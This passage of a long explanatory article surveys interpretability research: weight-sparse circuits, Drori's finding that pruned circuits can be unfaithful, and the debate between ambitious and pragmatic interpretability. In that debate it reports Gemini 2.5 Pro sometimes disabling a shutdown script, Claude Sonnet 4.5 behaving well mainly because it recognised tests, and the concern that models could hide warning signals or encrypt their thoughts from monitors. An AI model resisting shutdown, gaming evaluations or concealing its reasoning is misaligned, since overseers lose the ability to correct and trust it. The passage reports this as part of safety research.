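where $h_i^{\mathrm{d}}$ is the dense model's activations at point $i$, $S_i$ is the rest of the sparse model from there on, and $y^{\mathrm{d}}$ is the dense model's prediction. Models with $L$ layers could be mixed in $2^L$ ways, and the team trained only on mixtures that cross once.

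The researchers tried the bridges on two hand-picked nodes. In the first test, they gave a four-layer dense model a double-quoted string. They took the change that would make the sparse model's quote-type channel indicate a single-quoted string, and used the bridge to apply the corresponding change to the dense model. The dense model's probability of closing the string with a single quote rose steeply. In the second test, they altered a channel that tracks whether a line should end in a colon, and the effect was weaker. The tests show that the dense model has a direction for quote type that the bridge can find, but not that it computes quote type with the same circuit as the sparse model.

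Other groups have looked for sparse circuits in existing models without training a second, sparse model alongside them. Draye, Lei and colleagues (2025), in *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training*, trained GPT-2 and the seven-billion-parameter OLMo further until they used less than 0.5% of their attention connections between tokens, with little loss of accuracy. Circuits then had up to 100 times fewer edges, although these edges join whole attention heads and MLP layers, which are much coarser units than Gao's. Arora, Wu and colleagues, in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, found that an ordinary model's MLP neurons are as sparse a basis as autoencoder latents, and traced circuits through them directly. Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, rewrote each attention and MLP weight matrix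 in GPT-2 small as a product of two sparse ones, $W \approx AB$, and fine-tuned the nonzero values. The resulting model predicted text as well as a weight-sparse model they had pretrained with as many nonzero weights (a loss of 3.44 against 3.45), using under 1% of the training tokens. Its circuits also passed removal tests on all four tasks, while the pretrained model's circuits failed on two. The comparison did not closely follow Gao's method, since about a third of the weights were nonzero and the pretrained model had no activation sparsity.

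### Drori's replication

The 16-fold result depends on pruning, which searches for any small set of nodes that gets the right answers. It could find a set that solves the task in a way the full model doesn't. Drori (2026) tested for this in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, as part of the Anthropic Fellows Program. He trained one dense and three weight-sparse transformers, each with two layers, on two billion tokens of simple stories.

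He used three tasks in English. The first was to continue "when leo ran to the beach," with "he" or "she". The second was to continue sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged", where "him" is correct because it refers to the first person named. The third was to end a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

The main result mostly held up. On the two pronoun tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same task loss. On the punctuation task, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The models didn't all have the same number of nonzero weights, so this comparison is looser than the original. The circuits also looked interpretable, and Drori could explain in words how they worked.

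He then made a nonsense version of the first task, in which the right continuation was "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. No model would be expected to learn this rule. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave the "right" word a probability of over 95%. The real task needed about 10 nodes, so pruning did distinguish the two tasks, but a low loss and a small circuit don't prove that the full model contains the mechanism.

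Some circuits for the real tasks also behaved differently from the full models they were pruned from. In the full model, one attention head attended from the last token to the name. In the pruned circuit, it attended equally to every token, and it worked only because the remaining value channels were almost inactive except on names. A node in another circuit responded negatively to female names, but in the full model it responded positively to male names. Another node identified questions only after pruning.

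Drori last tested the circuits on new inputs. In the "urged" task, he pruned using only sentences in which the two people had different genders. A circuit can solve these by matching the first person's gender or by choosing the opposite of the second person's. For "when leo went to the shop, alex urged", the first rule gives "him" and the second gives "her". The full model gave the right pronoun an average probability of 81% on sentences like this, where both people have the same gender, so it must mostly have used the first rule. He pruned it 100 times from different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the target loss. Many of those 77 circuits followed the second rule and gave the right pronoun a probability near zero on the same-gender sentences.

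He found one way pruning can give misleading results. Before the output, the model rescales its activations to a standard size. Pruning removes most of what the nodes add to these activations, so the rescaling amplifies the little that remains. When he fixed the amount of rescaling at the full model's level, the circuits became much larger. They generalised better in one model and worse in another, so the rescaling explains only part of the problem.

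Drori's critique has two important limits. First, he set ablated nodes to zero because this usually gave smaller circuits than Gao's mean ablation. He later thought mean ablation might have been more faithful, though it would have needed about 100 nodes for a task as simple as choosing "he" or "she". Second, his findings concern the pruning algorithm, and he wrote that they have little bearing on whether weight-sparse training is a promising direction.

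Gao and colleagues had already acknowledged, in an appendix on faithfulness, that their circuits fell short of causal scrubbing. This test has two conditions: swapping two values of a node that an explanation treats as equivalent must make no difference, and neither must giving a node it treats as irrelevant any value that the node takes on real text. The circuits met the first condition only on some tasks, and early experiments suggested that even the second was much harder to meet than the mean-ablation test.

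They nevertheless argued that mean ablation was unlikely to make circuits look better than they are, since pushing a model into an unusual state should harm its performance much more often than help it. The nonsense task weakens this argument because it shows that a search through enough combinations can find the rare ones that help. The team's reverse test doesn't settle the question either. It shows that the full model needs the nodes in a circuit, but they may function differently there. The bracket-counting result is better supported than the 16-fold figure because the predicted errors appeared in the unpruned model.

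No full reply from Gao is known. One commenter under Drori's post called the demonstration that nodes change their behaviour "very crisp", and was surprised about zero ablation because "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". The wording suggests that the commenter is a member of Gao's team, but this is uncertain. Another commenter, who works on splitting weights into components, had seen similar problems with both zero and mean ablation. They proposed letting an adversary choose which of the discarded nodes to ablate, so that a circuit passes only if it survives the worst choice.

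### Individual weights

In July 2026, Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim tested weight-sparse models without pruning them in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*. They asked whether a short description can capture when a single weight matters, across all the text a model normally processes. They sampled nonzero weights from the MLP layers of four models: Gao's Python model, one sparse and one dense model from Drori with the same architecture, and Pythia-70m, a small dense model trained on The Pile.

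For each weight, they set it to zero and recorded where the model's predictions changed most. They showed those passages to a language model, Gemini 3 Flash, which wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions as short Python functions, such as one that checks whether the current token is "import" or "from". They then scored each description $f$ by

$$\mathrm{score}(f) = \min\big(\mathrm{recovery}(f),\; 1-\mathrm{inverse}(f)\big)$$

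Recovery is the share of the damage undone by restoring the weight only where its description holds, and inverse is the share undone by restoring it only where the description does not hold. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010. If restoring it where the description holds leaves 0.0001 of that increase, recovery is 0.9. If restoring it elsewhere leaves 0.0008, inverse is 0.2, and the score is 0.8. A weight passed if it scored at least 0.75 and its description held for no more than half of all tokens.

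A description can fit one sample of text by chance, so they repeated the scoring on new text. They used ten new samples for the strictest measure and required a weight to pass reliably.

| Model | Original text | New text | Ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao's Python model (sparse) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's story model (sparse) | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's story model (dense) | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
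| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

The abstract gives a range of 12–31% for sparse models, which matches none of these columns. An ICML 2026 abstract for what appears to be the same study, *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, gives 17–35% for sparse models and 5–9% for dense ones, which matches the middle column. The percentages also vary by up to about 30 points depending on which language model writes the descriptions, but the four models ranked in the same order in every case tested.

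The most informative comparison is between the two story models, where weights passed the strict test about six times as often in the sparse model as in the dense one. Part of that gap may arise because few weights in the dense models had a large effect on their own, and small effects are hard to tell from noise. Among the sparse models' most influential weights, about a quarter passed the strict test.

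Most nonzero weights failed even in the sparse models, though some may have failed only because the descriptions were too simple. Almost all the descriptions were based on one token or its immediate neighbours. For one weight in the quote-closing circuit, the best description based on the current token alone scored −0.98, and including the eight preceding tokens raised the score to 0.83. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim also stressed that a passing description shows when a weight matters but not what it computes.

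## December 2025 onward: Gao's case for ambitious interpretability and the replies

On 1 December 2025, Google DeepMind's interpretability team announced that it had stopped trying to completely reverse-engineer neural networks. Four days later, Gao published *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, in which he argued that researchers should keep pursuing this goal, which he called ambitious interpretability. In a comment under the post, he said this was his personal opinion and did not necessarily represent the views of OpenAI's interpretability team as a whole.

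Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) set out DeepMind's alternative in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. Researchers who follow it start from a problem that matters for making artificial general intelligence (AI that can do most intellectual work as well as people) go well. They then choose a proxy task, which is a measurable test of progress on today's models, and try the simplest methods on it before inventing new ones. The team was disappointed by ambitious interpretability work, including its own, but still regarded it as one bet among several. They answered "Maybe?" to the question "Aren't you just giving up?" because they had given up on fully reverse-engineering models but not on the goal it was supposed to serve.

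Neel Nanda, who leads the team, had been moving in this direction for a while. In July 2025 he told the podcaster Robert Wiblin that interpretability could not make anyone certain that a model wasn't deceptive, and that people shouldn't expect that certainty from other safety research either. Wiblin, summarizing in his own words, introduced the episode by describing the most ambitious vision of the field as "probably dead". Gao and Nanda disagreed amicably, and Nanda commented on drafts of Gao's post.

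### What full understanding would add

Gao first argued that several explanations often fit a model's behaviour equally well. A scheming model, which hides its real goals while appearing to cooperate, may behave just like an honest one. He compared this to fixing a bug in a program. A programmer can print a few values, rerun the program and guess at the cause, learning a little each time. With a debugger, the programmer sees the program's internal state directly and often finds several wrong assumptions at once.

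DeepMind's team gave an example in which reading a model's written reasoning and changing its prompt was enough, without examining its internals. Gemini 2.5 Pro was solving maths problems in a command-line environment when it was told that it would be shut down before it finished. It sometimes disabled the shutdown script, even when explicitly asked to allow the shutdown. Its reasoning suggested that it treated finishing the problems and accepting shutdown as conflicting. When the researchers specified in the prompt that shutdown took precedence, Gemini always complied. Gao, however, was worried about models that, unlike Gemini here, don't write down their reasons.

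Their other example is closer to Gao's concern. Claude Sonnet 4.5 showed no misaligned behaviour on Anthropic's existing tests because it had become good at recognising them. Anthropic's researchers used one pair of contrasting prompts to compute a direction in the model's activations. Subtracting that direction made the model less aware that it was in a test, and misaligned behaviour then appeared about 8% of the time. Nanda and colleagues cited this as proof that partial understanding can be very useful. They acknowledged that the direction might contain some concept related to misalignment, so that subtracting it *caused* the bad behaviour instead of revealing it, but they doubted that this had happened. A complete account of what the direction does would settle the matter, and Gao wants a debugger for questions of this kind.

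A commenter on Gao's post asked what "full understanding" could mean. The commenter thought it was impossible if it meant that one person could answer any question about a model without relying on another system, because an AI absorbs much of the world's detail and no human can hold all of that. Giving the person plenty of time for each question wouldn't help, because to be sure of any answer they would still have to rule out hidden structure elsewhere in the model that makes it wrong.

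The remaining option is to settle for answers that are much more reliable than those of pragmatic methods, though not certain. The commenter had become less hopeful about this too, partly because of self-repair, in which later parts of a network compensate for a part that researchers ablate, or remove. This can make an important part look useless. The commenter also asked why, if this weaker goal is the real one, it should be called ambitious instead of pragmatic.

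The objection counts against the slogan more than against the research programme. Gao conceded that he had no watertight definition of full understanding and that it might not be possible. The commenter liked most of the research he listed and thought much of it more likely than other work to apply to very different future systems, but disliked the appeal to a wonderful and probably unreachable goal. Another commenter, a mathematician, raised the possibility that every small region of the data might have its own correct explanation, with no single explanation that holds across all of them, which would make the goal even harder to define.

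*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability*, a reply to both camps from later that December, proposes getting around the limits of human memory by training an AI assistant to understand the model. The assistant would be trained on a task that requires knowledge of the model's internals, such as predicting what the model will do from its activations. In its example, one half of the assistant compresses the activations into a short list of concepts, and the other half answers a person's questions from that list alone. This might well scale better than circuits drawn by hand. However, the assistant could understand the model without people necessarily understanding it, and people would then need a reason to trust the assistant.

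### Whether understanding lasts

Gao also expected AGI to look very different from current models, and thought that understanding was more likely to carry over to it than a fix that works for unknown reasons. He compared such fixes to changing vaguely relevant settings in broken software until it runs again. Without knowing why the repair worked, nobody can predict when it will fail. Someone who understands why a safety method works might at least get some warning before it fails.

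Nanda and colleagues doubted this for two reasons. If AGI arrives soon, they expected the first truly dangerous systems to resemble today's language models, which makes studying the most capable current models a reasonable way to prepare. If AGI doesn't resemble them, it is hard to predict which findings will carry over, and they thought much existing interpretability work carried over poorly. They were especially wary of tiny models, including GPT-2 small, because a researcher can easily end up studying quirks that larger models don't share. The same concern could be raised about Gao's Python models. For people who wanted to work on something durable, they suggested topics that had stayed relevant for years and across model designs, such as superposition.

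One of Gao's supporters gave a different reason to think that partial methods won't last. Many pragmatic methods find a warning signal inside a model, or in its written reasoning, and developers then change the model until the signal goes away. This rewards models that hide the signal as well as models that stop misbehaving. Choosing among training methods by checking the signal afterwards creates less of this pressure than training directly against the signal, but still creates some. The supporter therefore thought that such methods can work only up to a point. Another commenter suggested that a model might in effect encrypt its thoughts and pass every test.

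Nanda accepts part of this. He told Wiblin that the ability to monitor a model's written reasoning was convenient but "very fragile", and that developers should avoid anything that would destroy it. The second half of the supporter's argument is weaker. The supporter said only that ambitious interpretability "may be" harder to fool, and nobody has tested that. Understanding a model better would help developers correct a problem at its source, but they could also train against a circuit, just as they can against a simple probe.

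### How to measure progress

Critics often say that without a definition of success, researchers can't tell whether their field is advancing. Gao replied that AI capabilities have no agreed end point either, yet they have improved very quickly against imperfect benchmarks. He proposed two kinds of measure for interpretability. One is the substitution test he also recommended for autoencoder latents, in which the model runs on values predicted from a written explanation. The other is causal scrubbing, or a successor to it, applied to circuits.

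By his account, every existing method scores zero on the strictest versions of these tests. He took this as good news because it means the field is nowhere near exhausting its measures. In the meantime, researchers have to use weaker tests and make progress by passing gradually stronger ones. But a circuit that passes a harder test may look no more impressive than an older one, so few people want to write the paper. To fix this, Gao wanted the field to value rigour more.

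But a test that every method fails can't show which of two methods is better. In practice, researchers have to compare methods using weaker tests, which can mislead them, as when pruning found a small circuit for Drori's nonsense task.

DeepMind's team spent much of 2024 improving the trade-off between sparsity and reconstruction error in sparse autoencoders, and later judged that it could have progressed much faster with proxy tasks. Lower error is hard to interpret unless it reaches zero, because nobody knows how much error is acceptable. The team therefore wanted to judge ambitious work by its results on tasks. It acknowledged that proxy tasks, like any stand-in for the real goal, can mislead, an effect Gao had measured for reward models in 2022. For example, a lie detector that responds only when a model openly admits to lying would do very well on a badly designed test but miss real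 deception.

The two positions are closer here than they look, because Nanda and colleagues count a falsifiable prediction as a proxy task. Such a prediction specifies the effect that a particular change should have if a hypothesis about a model is right. Gao's team made and confirmed one with the bracket-counting circuit. By DeepMind's standard, that result still lacks a link to a safety problem in a modern model.

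Some people thought this standard was a mistake. A commenter under the pragmatic post argued that the most important discoveries rarely come with a plan for their use, and that neither Newton nor Darwin could have said in advance how their theories would change the world. Nanda and colleagues agreed that undirected research might produce the largest breakthroughs and that some of the field should do it, but they thought too many interpretability researchers already preferred it. They themselves explore freely for about two weeks, then look for an objective test of whatever they have found.

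### From the IOI circuit to an interpretable GPT-1

As evidence that the field is making progress, Gao compared his team's circuits with a well-known 2022 circuit for indirect object identification (IOI) in GPT-2 small. In this task, the model completes sentences such as "When Ann and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a drink to" with the correct name, "Ann". The 2022 circuit contains more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, and leaves the MLP layers unexplained. Gao wrote that his team could now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about half a dozen attention channels and neurons.

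Twenty-five heads have 1,600 channels, so by this count the new circuits are more than 250 times smaller. This overstates the difference, because the earlier researchers worked with whole heads and did not look for the channels that mattered within each one. When Gao's team pruned a dense model and a sparse model in the same way, the dense model's circuits had about 16 times as many edges.

The new circuits also passed a somewhat stricter test. Both groups used mean ablation, but the IOI researchers averaged over prompts for the task and Gao's team over the whole pretraining dataset. If a node has a value of 3 on every task prompt and is close to 0 on nearly all other text, replacing its value with the task average changes nothing, so the circuit benefits from the node without having to include it. Replacing it with the pretraining average, which is near 0, removes the node's contribution,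 so the circuit has to include the node if it matters for the task.

The main reason for caution, which Gao gave in a footnote, is that his team built new models designed to be readable, while the IOI researchers explained an existing model, which is a different and probably harder task. He didn't think this invalidated the comparison, because he guessed that his methods could be extended to existing models. The bridges are a start on that, but DeepMind's team saw no sign that inherently interpretable models would become efficient enough for frontier use. Gao also wrote that neurons and connections picked at random from his models were generally much less interpretable than the ones in his circuits. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim later tested individual weights for interpretability, and most failed.

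Gao accepted that weight-sparse training wouldn't reach frontier models. He thought researchers could produce an interpretable model at the level of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model, from 2018, if they designed good measures of interpretability and improved their methods against them. Studying that model would teach them a lot about how to build an interpretable GPT-2. They might also find patterns that recur throughout such models, and could then design methods that use less compute by looking for those patterns. He thought a method that needs a lot of compute was worth using at the beginning because it imposes few assumptions about what researchers will find.

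A quicker approach would be to explain only a small part of an existing model. Researchers could train bridges on one narrow kind of text. Or they could make only part of a network sparse and confine a behaviour to that part using gradient routing, which controls which parts of a network learn from which data. Gao was also enthusiastic about work very different from his own, including methods that split a model's weights into simpler components and mathematical theories of how networks generalise.

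Everything after the interpretable GPT-1 depends on large and small models sharing those recurring patterns. Gao gave no evidence that they do, and DeepMind's team doubted it for tiny models. Time is another difficulty. Nanda and colleagues wanted research to be useful within about ten years, and gave special weight to the next two to five. The supporter who argued that partial methods have a ceiling thought the existing ambitious approaches could produce useful results after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of help from AI.

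### Are dense networks already readable?

Gao chose his method because he believes ordinary networks are tangled, so researchers must either separate their features after training or train the network differently. Two lines of work in 2026 challenged this belief. In January, Arora and colleagues reported that circuits made of an ordinary model's own neurons can be as sparse as those made of autoencoder latents. In October, Nick Cammarata, a former OpenAI researcher now at the AI company Goodfire, made a much broader claim in a 26,000-word essay.

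In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, Cammarata disputes the evidence for superposition that he helped produce. In 2019, he and Chris Olah found a circuit in InceptionV1, an early image-recognition model, in which a car feature seemed to spread across several unrelated dog neurons. *Zoom In* presented this as an example of superposition, on the reasoning that later neurons could recover the car feature from that combination. Cammarata now says that no later neuron does this and that he knows of no other published example.

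He blames InceptionV1's design for most of the confusion. Almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. He retrained the model at the same size and on the same data, but with later design improvements that engineers had introduced to help deep layers learn. By his count, 99–100% of the neurons in that layer were then easy to interpret. He also trained versions across a 300-fold range of sizes. Neurons in the smaller networks covered broader categories, so that one neuron responded to many kinds of car where a larger network had a neuron for each kind. Under the superposition hypothesis, a smaller network should instead pack more unrelated things into each neuron.

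Cammarata attributes most of the remaining mixed neurons to what he calls recursive generalization, in which a neuron extends its role in small steps during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then extended to "diy" and finally to "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". Someone who saw only the finished neuron would think its roles were unrelated.

Cammarata's evidence for language models is more preliminary. In Qwen3-32B, an open Chinese model, he estimates that about 90% of what he calls neuron poles have one main job, about 7% have two related jobs, and 2–4% are not yet understood. An automated study he had started at OpenAI in 2023 found about 1.7% of neurons interpretable by its most generous measure. He calls the essay a working hypothesis and warns that the percentages depend on what counts as one job and on how many weak activations the researcher includes.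 Gao had raised the same problem about weak activations with his example of dogs on jetskis. The weaker activations Cammarata looked at were usually related to the main job, but he had examined only small samples closely.

In November, Goodfire followed with a technical companion, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, in which Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) concluded that neurons are sparse, easy to describe briefly and predictable. They tested written descriptions in several ways, including simulating a neuron's activations from its description. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) highlighted their finding that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations in mixture-of-experts models raised the loss by only 2.9%. This is good evidence that strong activations account for most of the models' performance. It is less clear how much ability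 the models lost, since a small percentage increase in loss can hide a large drop in ability, as it did with the GPT-4 autoencoder in 2024.

The essay drew great enthusiasm online and several sharp criticisms, which *Media Monitor* (2026) summarised from a report in MIT Technology Review. Chris Potts of Stanford University considered it little more than a hunch that made none of the underlying problems easier. Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who had worked with Gao on the reward-model study, wrote that researchers understand less than 0.01% of the inner workings of top models, and that the essay gave the public an unrealistic picture. Nanda found the work interesting but did not think it changed the outlook much. Cammarata agreed that some readers had taken his claims too far, and said it was still unclear how much combinations of neurons matter.

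Hilton's 0.01% and Cammarata's 90% can both be reasonable, because knowing when a neuron activates is only a small part of knowing how a network computes its answer. In GPT-2 small, a neuron in the last of the twelve layers can receive input through the residual stream from 33,792 neurons in the eleven earlier layers, and nearly all of those connections are nonzero. Even if every neuron had a perfect label, a researcher would still have to find which connections matter. Arora's circuits show that the number can be small for a particular task. Gao wants it to be small for every input, and making the neurons of a dense model readable doesn't achieve that. The Goodfire results therefore weaken the case for sparse autoencoders more than the case for sparse weights. If the results hold up, they also make Gao's larger goal look more realistic than it did when he defended it.

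The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reported in November 2026 that OpenAI had discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire, and that Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, was particularly interested in Cammarata's research. Gao does not appear to have commented publicly on the essay.
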